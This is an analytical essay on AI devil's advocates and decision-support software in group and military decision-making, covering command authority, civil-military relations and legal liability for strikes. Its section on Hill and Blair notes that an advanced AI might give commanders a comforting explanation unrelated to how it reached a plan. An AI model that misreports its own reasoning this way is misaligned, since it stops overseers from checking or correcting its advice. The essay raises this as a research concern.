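After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up a small permanent office to challenge its own analysts. The office is often known by the Aramaic phrase *Ipcha Mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that experienced officers in the office send papers disputing the analysts' conclusions directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers. These officers are assigned to dissent, but ordinary analysts who sincerely disagree with their superiors can also write "different opinion" memos.

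Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. Israeli media later reported that the head of the review office had circulated warnings about Hamas in the preceding weeks. The episode shows that a dissenter with direct access to the top can fail to change minds. An office whose job is to disagree has particular difficulty changing them, because its readers expect it to disagree. One failure doesn't show that the office is useless, though, since nobody would notice a surprise that it had prevented.

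### A language model as devil's advocate

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested software as a devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a deliberately flawed AI model. In 96 of the groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 also raised objections. It challenged either the AI's advice or the majority's first opinion, either once at the start or throughout the discussion.

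Of the four chatbot versions, only the one that kept challenging the AI's advice made groups significantly more accurate. Challenging the majority had no significant effect. This evidence is weak, because with four versions, at least one result that strong would occur by chance in roughly one experiment in six. If the pattern holds, software may be more useful for getting a staff to question another system's estimate of 45% than the staff's own estimate of 70%.

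The people in the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. A headquarters that judged such a tool by whether officers liked it could therefore get rid of one that was helping. Some groups ignored the chatbot when it repeated itself.

Nobody in these groups had power over anyone else. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a hierarchy. They divided 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The groups made business decisions such as whom to promote. The researchers' instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior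 towards a bold one.

Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, a language model posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other 12, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature. The juniors' averages were:

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed messages |
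|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (out of 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (out of 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (out of 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The AI's counterarguments made juniors feel better, and one was glad not to be the only person who stood out, but on average juniors typed slightly less than they had without AI. Juniors who could use the private channel typed more, though the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The final decision matched the seniors' preference in about 80% of cases.

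The private channel probably backfired because the juniors could see the seniors ignoring their views. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said afterwards. If the supply officer raised a worry about fuel through the headquarters' software, the general might give it less weight than if the officer had said it aloud. The officer would also see the general dismiss it, and speaking up next time could seem even more futile.

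Each version had only 12 juniors, who had held their rank for less than two hours. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI improved any decisions. The earlier *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports that counterarguments raised satisfaction in 12 groups. But its scores match those of the counterargument groups in the 2026 paper so closely that both papers probably describe the same people, so it should not count as a replication. One senior in the earlier paper recalled ignoring the AI more and more as the discussion went on.

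People seem to find a machine's disagreement easiest to dismiss when they agree with each other. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) describes pairs of people who held discussions with an AI agent. One participant summed up the pair's reaction to its disagreement as "who cares?" Another said the pair saw no need to convince the agent because they already agreed with each other.

### Drawing out what people know

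Software can also help a group by getting its members to share what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when the group agreed too quickly. The model was not told which candidate was best.

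Without the model, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the best candidate. When the model wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did, and when it wrote to each member privately, 26 of another 46 did. Groups that received shared messages revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the model. With private messages the average was 1.9, not significantly higher than 1.7.

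This is the best evidence that a machine can get people to say more of what they know. It is weaker evidence that devil's advocacy helps, because the model did three things and the experiment can't separate their effects. Asking a quiet member for their view may have mattered more than arguing against the group. The task was also easier than opposing a general. Nobody had rank, and the members' information initially pointed to different candidates, so there was no favoured plan to defend.

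*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025), a larger experiment, assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that had to choose a city for a sporting event, again by pooling information. A language model got the least active members to contribute more, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. The smaller, newer experiment used a later model and timed each message to suit the discussion, which might explain its more encouraging result. A staff can share more information without making better decisions, because somebody still has to combine it and act on it.

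### Trials with military planners

Officers have used language models in several planning exercises, but none of the exercises compared similar staffs with and without a dissenting machine. The evidence therefore consists of some observations of what officers did and many impressions of whether the models helped.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system, for an initial plan. The plan looked sound, but about 30 minutes into the game the players noticed that it ignored limits on resources. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf judge that the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

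In that case, the software approved a plan that people correctly doubted, and an officer used its approval as an argument against them. A system that usually gives warnings could have the same effect when it gives none, since an officer with a vague worry would have to explain why the machine missed it.

In another exercise that month, students wrote American policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack and never mentioned Taiwan. Donovan didn't mention it either, and a human facilitator pointed out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason in the way unprecedented situations require. One omission by a system running a 2024 model can't establish that, and they call their evidence anecdotal. The students also settled on a much less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended, so they had not simply followed its advice.

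A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division gave AI a more limited role during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say the brigade used AI to draft orders but developed its courses of action without it. The brigade's executive officer, who runs the staff, also had an AI tool write difficult questions about the plan and took them into a meeting. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

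This arrangement avoids the problem that Lee and colleagues found, because a senior human asked the questions and the staff could not easily ignore them. The captains believed it made the planning more rigorous, but they don't report whether anyone raised a doubt they would otherwise have kept quiet. They found factual errors in the AI's work, including travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. An objection based on such an error could embarrass an officer who repeated it and make the staff slower to take up the next objection.

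Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which an AI's estimate contradicted the staff's more pessimistic view. Three friendly companies attacked a force of more than five to pin it in place. The AI estimated that the attackers would keep 75% of their combat power while the defenders fell to 40%. The staff doubted this and asked for the reasoning. The estimate assumed full support from aircraft and artillery, while the officers had assumed, without saying so, that the support would have little effect. When they reran the fight with weak air and artillery support, the attackers' estimated remaining combat power fell to 55%.

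Staff members say in their article that this proved the AI's logic was sound. It shows that the estimate depended on air and artillery support, but not that a real battle would have gone the same way. They had also found that detailed descriptions of friendly actions skewed the AI's results in favour of friendly forces. But the disagreement was useful even if the AI was wrong, because it exposed an assumption that the officers could discuss without having to accuse a colleague of making it.

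*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) drew on surveys and the vendor's usage records from four exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College. Students used a language model most while analysing the mission and less in the later stages. They often asked each other instead, especially when working in their own speciality.

This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that officers with relevant expertise don't readily hand their thinking over to software. It also means an optional tool may go unused when the staff compares courses of action, which is when it could do the most to challenge a favoured plan.

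### When anyone can order an objection

Some evidence suggests that machine dissent helps people speak up, but the effect looks small and depends on how the group uses the machine. Juniors felt less alone when software disagreed with their seniors, and groups of equals shared more information when software prompted them. No experiment here shows juniors contradicting powerful seniors more often because a machine did so first. There is even less evidence that people stop objecting when a machine objects. In the military trials, the clearest danger arose when a machine's approval gave an officer a reason to dismiss a sound objection.

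Objections could still carry less weight when they are easy to produce. Anyone in the headquarters can ask a language model for ten reasons why the attack will fail, and it will probably find ten whether the plan is good or bad. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the plan has a serious flaw, and that the model produces a worrying objection to 95% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones. An objection from the model would then raise the chance of a flaw only to about 31%. If the supply officer objects to half of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones, the officer's objection would raise the chance from 30% to about 81%.

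The general would therefore be right to give little weight to the mere fact that a model produced an objection. A planner could just as easily ask it for ten reasons why the attack will succeed, and a rival could request objections only to plans they dislike. The content of an objection can still matter. If the objection is that the tanks will run out of fuel 20 kilometres short of the town, the supply officer can check the distance and the fuel, regardless of who or what raised it.

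If the officer finds that the software's objection is correct and tells the general so, the objection now comes from someone who knows the subject, believes the objection and is willing to be blamed if it is wrong, rather than from a devil's advocate. The software helps the officer by suggesting where to look, but the officer still has to raise the objection with the general.

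## How does machine advice change a commander's authority?

Suppose the general hears the supply officer out, overrides the software's 45% estimate, attacks the town and loses. The general still commands the division, and no brigade commander may refuse a lawful order because the software made the better forecast. But the next time the general disagrees with the software, some brigade commanders will doubt the general.

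A commander's formal authority, the right to decide, comes from law and appointment. Expert standing is other people's belief that the commander is probably right, and it comes from experience, results and reputation. A newly promoted general has all the authority of the post but may have little expert standing, while a respected sergeant may have high standing and little formal authority.

Software holds no appointment, so its advice does not normally change a commander's formal authority. It can change the commander's standing as an expert, because everyone in the headquarters now has a second forecast to compare with the commander's. A commander who overrides the software several times and wins will gain standing. If a commander overrides it once and loses, people may read too much into the defeat, which is only weak evidence that the software forecasts better.

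When a commander loses standing, superiors ask more questions, and subordinates want more reasons before they commit to a plan. A general who has to spend an hour defending every override will probably make fewer of them, even though the right to override has not changed.

### Politicians and generals

At the top of the hierarchy, the commander advises a politician, who decides. The political scientist Eliot Cohen called their exchange an "unequal dialogue" because both sides should argue frankly but the politician has final authority. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, argues that AI could shift influence towards the generals.

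Military advice is largely a matter of opinion, even when the adviser is experienced. Wolfowitz could dismiss General Shinseki's troop estimate for Iraq partly because Shinseki had only professional judgement to support it. Echevarria expects that computer analysis of past wars, war games and simulations will remove some of the military's false assumptions and bring its advice closer to verifiable fact. A politician who overruled such advice and was wrong would face serious political consequences, especially in a country that respects its officers more than its politicians. Politicians would therefore keep the legal authority to decide but defer in practice. Even imperfect software could have this effect if it outperformed human judgement consistently enough for the public to believe in it.

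Echevarria calls the article speculative, and its weak point is how a system would earn that reputation. He compares strategy with American football, in which West Point's team uses analytics to decide whether to gamble on fourth down, normally its last chance to keep the ball. A team faces this choice many times, yet West Point's success rate still fell from 85.7% in 2018 to 66.7% in 2019. A president makes few decisions about war, and no two wars are alike, so a system might need decades to build a convincing record.

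Politicians could also buy rival analytics, as Echevarria points out. They and the generals would then argue over whose analytics to trust, and the company with the best record could charge a high price for its support. A second opinion would make it easier for a politician to disagree with the generals, but it would also involve a vendor in the discussion. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a vendor can have its own views on how customers should use its product. The public may tolerate this, judging by ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,976 adults that the Washington think tank published during the dispute.

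Officers might gain some power from machine advice, but they would also be judged on how they used it. Echevarria imagines the military censuring some commanders for ignoring the official analytics and removing others for not knowing when to override them.

Two surveys help to distinguish the political risk of overruling a general from that of overruling a machine. *No Right to Be Wrong*, based on a June 2019 survey of 1,921 Americans, found them extraordinarily deferential to the military's judgement about when to use force. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy told Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. People blamed the judge about 6% more if the judge had overruled an algorithm that recommended jail than if the judge had decided without advice, and about 9% more if the judge had agreed with an algorithm that recommended probation. The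 difference between these two increases was not statistically significant, and a later sample showed no clear effect of either overruling the algorithm or agreeing with it.

Although a courtroom is very different from a war, the results suggest that a politician risks more by contradicting generals than by contradicting software. The main effect of analytics might therefore be to make a popular general even harder to contradict.

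Having the better forecast does not by itself entitle a general to decide. The political scientist Peter Feaver argued in 2003 that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Voters can remove a government that starts a disastrous war but can't remove a general, so the government should choose. Modern War Institute's *A Deferential Partisan Public and the Future of Democratic Civil-Military Relations* adds that officers should give their views privately and not try to shape policy by going public. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) describes the scholar Jim Golby's view that people should ask whether officers gave candid expert advice before a decision, instead of whether they should resign over it.

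Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, looked back over thirty years and concluded that the norm strains military professionalism. Machine forecasts could add to that strain, because an officer may find it harder to watch a minister ignore a tested forecast than an opinion, and because a single percentage is easy to leak.

Feaver's principle that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong rests on elections, so a general can't simply claim the same right against the software. A general's right to override the software comes from superiors, who can remove a general who uses that right badly.

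### One estimate, two headquarters

The general's division belongs to a corps, a larger force under a more senior commander. The US Army and most of its allies aspire to mission command, in which a superior explains what to achieve and why, and lets the subordinate decide how. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) lists competence, mutual trust, a shared understanding of the situation and a willingness to accept risk among the requirements for this.

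Suppose the corps commander has told the general to keep the enemy's reserves away from a river crossing until Thursday. The general decides to do this by attacking the town. Both headquarters use the same software, so the corps commander sees the 45% estimate as soon as the general does.

The two commanders may know different things. The general's troops have just captured a prisoner who describes an ammunition shortage in the town, and nobody has entered this into the software. If such an account is twice as likely when the attack would succeed as when it would fail, the chance of success rises from 45% to 62%, just above the 60% the general needs to justify attacking. A corps commander who cancelled the attack because of the software's 45% estimate would be overruling a better-informed officer.

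The two commanders may also have different priorities. Suppose there is no prisoner and both accept the 45% chance of success. The general needs a 60% chance because the division would gain 100 points from success and lose 150 from failure. The corps might also gain 100 points from success but lose only 50 from failure, because even a failed attack would draw the enemy's reserves away from the river. The corps would then favour the attack at any chance above 33%. At 45%, the attack is worth 17.5 points to the corps and −37.5 to the division.

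Under mission command, the general would tell the corps commander what the prisoner said, or the corps commander would explain how much the river crossing matters. The general would then choose a method, perhaps one that holds the reserves with less harm to the division. The shared estimate could help by prompting this conversation early. It could also replace the conversation, because the corps commander has a number that seems to justify deciding alone.

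Senior commanders have given in to the temptation to direct small units themselves before. The historian Martin van Creveld describes American battalion, brigade and division commanders in Vietnam circling in helicopters, one above another, over a single company's firefight. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed mission command in the nineteenth century largely because armies had become too fast and too spread out for one person to direct. An AI-generated picture of the whole battlefield weakens that reason for delegating. The article also cites the French Army's observation that centralising digital tools can discourage subordinates' initiative. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) describes similar pressure in the US Army, caused by a culture that favours technology and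 efficiency and by the better information now available at higher levels.

If the corps stepped in whenever a plan scored below 50%, its divisions would soon learn to submit plans that score well. Those plans might be the ones that most resemble past operations, and an enemy could find them the easiest to predict. The divisions would also get less practice at deciding alone, which they would have to do if the enemy jammed their communications.

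Others think AI could strengthen mission command. Ropelewski, in Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), hopes that it will improve shared understanding if the Army trains leaders not to rely too heavily on its recommendations. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* treats unequal information as a pillar of mission command, and proposes that software condense reports on their way up and send concise guidance down. The corps commander might then see whether the reserves are likely to reach the river, but not the odds of each attack. Both sides argue from history and doctrine, because nobody seems to have tested whether commanders take fewer risks when their superiors can see the odds.

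### When any officer can cite the system

The software gives subordinates in the general's own headquarters something to cite. A major who thinks the attack will fail can now point to the software's 45% estimate instead of relying only on personal opinion. The general could quickly dismiss the major as inexperienced, but will need to give the staff some reason for rejecting the estimate.

Officers can cite the same system for opposite conclusions. Suppose a simulation gives an attack a 60% chance of success if enemy reinforcements are slow and 30% if they are fast. An operations officer who wants to attack can accurately quote the first figure, and a worried supply officer the second. They disagree about how fast the enemy can move, and the general should make them argue about that, because quoting the simulation doesn't make either of them more expert on enemy movement.

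An officer can also use the software to end a discussion that should continue, as a player did in the Army War College's game. A general in command who liked the forecast could likewise use it to silence the major.

Lindsay (2023) writes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commanders often press subordinates to explain and justify their decisions, and expect staff officers to support their assessments with evidence. This older standard would help here. A major who cites the 45% without knowing what the software assumed has not met it, and neither has a general who rejects the figure on instinct, although the general is entitled to reject it.

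Fewer people may be left to have these arguments. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, cites a 2024 report on the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire-support team used AI to do work with 20 people that had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. Pfaff thinks the staff's job is moving from assembling the picture of the battle to interpreting it. But officers who assemble it by hand learn where its weak points are, and a general who suspects that the 45% is wrong needs somebody who knows those weak points. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, worry about a more extreme outcome, in which faster wars and new technology centralise command at the political or strategic level and bypass the staff's advice.

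A major is free to cite the software to a general until the general decides. After that, a major who carries out the order slowly because the software gave it a 45% chance of success is disobeying.

### Prediction and judgement

The general and the corps commander could both accept the 45% and still disagree about whether to attack, because a forecast is only one part of a decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides decisions into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a vehicle is a tank or an attack will succeed. Judgement means deciding what each outcome is worth. In Lindsay's example, a weather forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much one minds getting wet or carrying it. In the general's case, the 45% is a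 prediction, and the values of 100 and −150 points are judgements.

Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow an argument from economics. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. AI makes predictions cheaper, so armies will make more of them, and somebody has to decide what each one means for the mission. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) they conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. How much of a task a machine can take over depends on the data and on how hard the judgement is:

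| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement that people can define in advance | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The distinction also helps to explain when AI will centralise command. If superiors can specify in advance what to do in each situation, they can use machines to apply their judgement everywhere, and they gain power. If situations vary too much for that, subordinates have to judge each case. For example, a corps could forbid its divisions to attack with less than a 60% chance of success. But this rule would have prevented the attack that protected the river crossing, which was worth making at any chance of success above 33%.

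Goldfarb and Lindsay expect spreading judgement more widely to cause problems. Junior officers will need to understand politics, and politicians will need to understand the technical choices behind a prediction. The unequal dialogue would then extend into tactical matters, where more people could block a decision and it would be less clear who had made it.

Part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is out of date. They expected sparse and unreliable data to keep machines weak at predicting war, but AI systems now forecast many public events about as well as the best human forecasters do. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but maintains that nobody can rely on it for judgement. Even so, a language model will offer a judgement if someone asks whether an attack is worth the risk.

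The argument is stronger as a claim about whose values should count. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, describes the highest form of judgement as deciding what is worth killing and dying for. A model might answer that question thoughtfully, but its answer would not be a country's decision, because nobody authorised the model to make it.

Human judgement could also become more important without making generals more respected. Much of a general's standing comes from predicting well, such as knowing from experience which attacks tend to fail. If software predicts equally well, the general is left to decide which risks are worth taking. Experience helps with that too, but it gives the general less of an advantage over a minister, or over the brigade commander whose soldiers would die.

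### Strategies a commander can't understand

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) imagine a future in which commanders struggle to exercise their own judgement. They expect advanced AI to devise far better strategies than people can, and the most creative strategies to be the hardest to understand. Asking the AI to explain a plan might not help, because it could give a comforting account that had little to do with how it reached the plan, and nobody would have time to check. Commanders would have to either reject plans that might win the war or carry out strategies they can't understand.

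Hill and Blair compare a general who receives a baffling plan from a machine with General Sherman in the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, during the American Civil War. Sherman's commander, General Grant, marched deep into enemy territory without secure supply lines. Sherman thought the plan reckless but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell. Sherman, however, knew and trusted Grant. A general who carried out the machine's plan would have no such superior to trust, and would be the one giving the order.

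Hill and Blair's examples of superhuman strategy come from games, and they do not give an example of a machine outplanning commanders in a real war. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. Go has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and a program can practise by playing against itself. In war, the enemy can do things that no simulation included, and people have to decide what counts as winning.

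If software did produce a strategy that a general couldn't follow, prediction would be harder to separate from judgement. Eisenhower could use a weather forecast without understanding the meteorology, because the forecast left the decision to him. A strategy already contains many decisions, including which brigade to expose and which town to shell. The people who trained and configured the software may then have settled for the general how much the brigade and the town are worth. Even without understanding the strategy's logic, the general could regain some control by asking about the likely casualties, the danger to civilians and what would happen if it failed. The answers would allow a real choice, but only if the software predicts those consequences well.

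Hill and Blair suggest adapting a check used by artillery units, whose gunners go ahead only when independently calculated firing solutions match. Several separately developed AIs would analyse the same problem. If they agreed, the commander would receive their recommendation, and if they disagreed, people would investigate. Suppose three AIs each endorse a bad plan 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will endorse it less than 1% of the time. If they all learned from the same flawed records, the figure could be as high as 20%.

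The comparison with artillery is also limited, because two gunners who calculate where a shell will land are answering a question with one correct answer. Three AIs might all identify a route through a crowded city as the quickest way to win, but the general would still have to decide whether speed was worth the deaths.

### What doctrine says about who decides

Official American statements consistently leave decisions to people. The US Army's manual on mission command, ADP 6-0, describes how commanders make decisions and empower subordinates to make their own. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they use AI. The US Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes the current goal as enabling "human decisions at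 machine speed". In the ITIF survey, 79% of American respondents said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

China keeps most of its operational doctrine secret. Lim's counts showed that *PLA Daily* increasingly affirms that commanders have the final say, but the newspaper's articles are not regulations. The Chinese army also divides authority differently. A unit's Communist Party committee decides major questions collectively, and its political commissar ranks equally with its commander, although the commander can act alone in an emergency. A machine assessment that contradicts the commander could therefore strengthen the position of a commissar who already disagreed.

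Britain follows the NATO approach to mission command. Its Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and defined means of controlling them. It also requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs. A commander could hardly meet that requirement while carrying out one of the incomprehensible strategies that Hill and Blair describe.

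These American and British documents give the general the final decision, but they do not set out what a commander should do after disagreeing with a decision-support system. They leave open whether the general should write down a reason for the override, tell the corps about the 45% or get a second opinion first. No published Chinese rule is known to cover this either.

An older US Army practice could matter more than any of these statements. Riskier activities generally need approval from a more senior commander, and people have traditionally rated the risk. If a headquarters let software rate it instead, the software could use a 45% forecast to classify the attack as too risky for the general to approve, and the decision would go up to the corps. The general would then lose the right to make that decision, even though the Army had never given the software any authority.

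## Who answers when a commander overrules the machine, or follows it?

If the general overrides the software's 45% forecast, attacks the town and loses, the general has probably broken no law. The law of war protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, but it mostly leaves commanders free to take bad risks with their own soldiers. Losing a battle isn't a crime, though superiors may dismiss the general and a military court could punish serious neglect of duty.

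The law requires much more of commanders when a warning concerns civilians. A record of such a warning can become evidence of what the commander knew, and that prospect may change how commanders use the software.

### The legal duties a warning affects

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that customary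 law imposes the same duty to verify targets in the Iran war.

A warning gives the commander something specific to verify. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that an army using AI to choose targets must also take precautions to ensure the system is accurate and reliable. If that is right, a commander can't meet that duty by relying on "no civilians detected" from software that nobody has tested.

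Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. This principle is usually traced to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his troops to destroy homes and other buildings while retreating through northern Norway in 1944. He gave the order because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because he could honestly have believed that the danger, as it appeared to him at the time, justified the order. The rule protects a commander who makes an honest mistake, but a warning on the commander's own screen is hard to dismiss because it was plainly available.

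Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers crimes by a commander's subordinates. Commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their control were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. If a brigade repeatedly shells houses that the software has marked as full of civilians, a general who receives a weekly summary of those warnings could be liable even without opening it.

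Article 28 applies only if the subordinates committed a crime themselves, so it does not make every bad strike a crime. If the general personally orders the strike, prosecutors would look mainly at the general's own state of mind. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and knowing there is a 40% chance that civilians are present is different from knowing that civilians will die. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter and accepted that recklessly attacking civilians could be enough. National military law can also punish carelessness. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes a legal analysis of Article 92 of the US military code, under which a prosecutor has to prove only that a duty existed and that the accused culpably neglected it.

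### A 40% chance of civilians

Suppose enemy officers are directing artillery from a building. The headquarters' software estimates a 40% chance that civilians are also inside. The general orders a strike, which kills the officers and ten members of a family who were sheltering in the cellar.

The strike is not automatically unlawful, because the enemy's use of the building made it a military target. If the general thought there was a 40% chance that ten civilians were there, the expected loss was four. The strike's legality depends on whether that expected harm was excessive compared with the value of stopping the artillery, and whether the general could feasibly have reduced it. The answer would be very different if the 40% were the chance that the building was an ordinary house with no enemy in it. A 40% chance leaves considerable doubt, and Additional Protocol I requires commanders to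 presume, in case of doubt, that a house or school is not in military use.

Without a log, prosecutors would have to rely largely on the memories of staff officers, whose careers may depend on the general. A log could establish much more:

| Entry in the log | What prosecutors could show | What they would still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40: the software displays the 40% estimate | The information was available before the strike | Whether the general saw it |
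| 09:42: the general opens the estimate | The general knew of a serious risk | Whether the general believed the figure |
| 09:43: a drone is free nearby | The general could have ordered a check | Whether there was time to wait for it |
| 09:45: the general approves the strike and enters no reason | Nobody recorded a check or a justification | Whether the general had a reason and did not record it |

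The general could reply that the artillery was killing soldiers and would have moved before a drone arrived. Or the general might have had better information than the software. Suppose a drone with an 80% chance of spotting any civilians present had already watched the building and seen none. The chance that civilians were there would then have fallen from 40% to about 12%. If the log includes the drone's report, it could help acquit the general.

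The log may also be one-sided, because it records the software's estimate to the minute but may not record what a scout said over the radio or what the general saw through binoculars. A court would then have a precise account of the warning but only the general's memory of the reasons for overriding it. Nasu (2025) distinguishes how armies apply targeting law during operations, through training and supervision, from how courts apply it afterwards. The software's 40% estimate should prompt the general to look again before the strike, and it later helps a court decide whether the general did so.

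The general's defence would be stronger if the software often overstated the chance that civilians were present. Suppose the headquarters had checked 200 earlier buildings where the software put that chance at about 40%. Finding civilians in 80 of them would have given the general good reason to believe the figure, but if only ten had held civilians, the general could reasonably have treated the 40% as 5%.

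The general would need to have known about this record before the strike. If an expert discovers during the trial that the software was unreliable, that doesn't show the general had a good reason to ignore it. A poor record also doesn't remove the duty to verify. If a drone could have checked the building in five minutes at no risk, even a 5% chance of killing a family might have been reason enough to send it.

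### Why commanders might follow the machine or stop asking it

Suppose an army punishes a commander severely for wrongly overriding the software but mostly excuses one who wrongly follows it. Let the penalty be ten points for a wrong override, two for wrongly following, and zero for a right decision. If the commander puts the probability that the software is wrong at q, the expected penalty is 10(1 − q) for overriding and 2q for following. A commander who cared only about avoiding blame would override only if q were above 10/12, or about 83%.

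With these penalties, a commander who is 80% sure that the software is wrong will still follow it. If the software has warned of civilians, following it may save lives, although it could also let the enemy's guns keep firing. If the software has recommended striking a building that the commander believes is a school, following it could kill children. Real commanders care about much more than blame, but an army should not set penalties that make it against a commander's own interests to stop a bad strike.

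Commanders can also avoid creating the evidence. A general who suspects that the software would report a high chance that civilians are present could decide not to ask. The staff could achieve the same result less obviously by setting the software to display only risks above 50%, which would keep the 40% estimate off the general's screen.

How well this would protect the general depends on the offence. If the crime requires knowledge, the lack of a warning makes guilt harder to prove. It helps much less against a charge of neglecting a duty, because failing to make an easy check could itself be the neglect. Staying ignorant also doesn't satisfy Article 57, which requires commanders to seek information as well as respond to it. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest where the law punishes commanders only for what they actually knew, and where nobody investigates what they could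 have asked.

### Whom do people blame?

The public does seem to blame people less when a machine does more of the work. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, in which they varied the machine's autonomy and asked how much blame a drone operator deserved when a mistake killed civilians. Respondents blamed the operator less when the machine had more autonomy, although autonomy had little effect on their trust in the system's reliability.

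This evidence applies only indirectly to commanders, because the participants judged operators whose machines did varying shares of the work, whereas the general makes the whole decision. The public may also be right to blame operators less when those operators had little real influence. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the person who approves a machine's output can become "ornamental", giving only the appearance of control.

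A medical experiment is closer to the case of a commander who overrides a warning. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published it in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants learned that an AI had found the abnormality, and others that the AI had missed it too. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells such software, gives the shares of participants who held the radiologist liable:

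| | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns, so the difference of 15 to 23 percentage points comes from the AI's disagreement. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something an AI had found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

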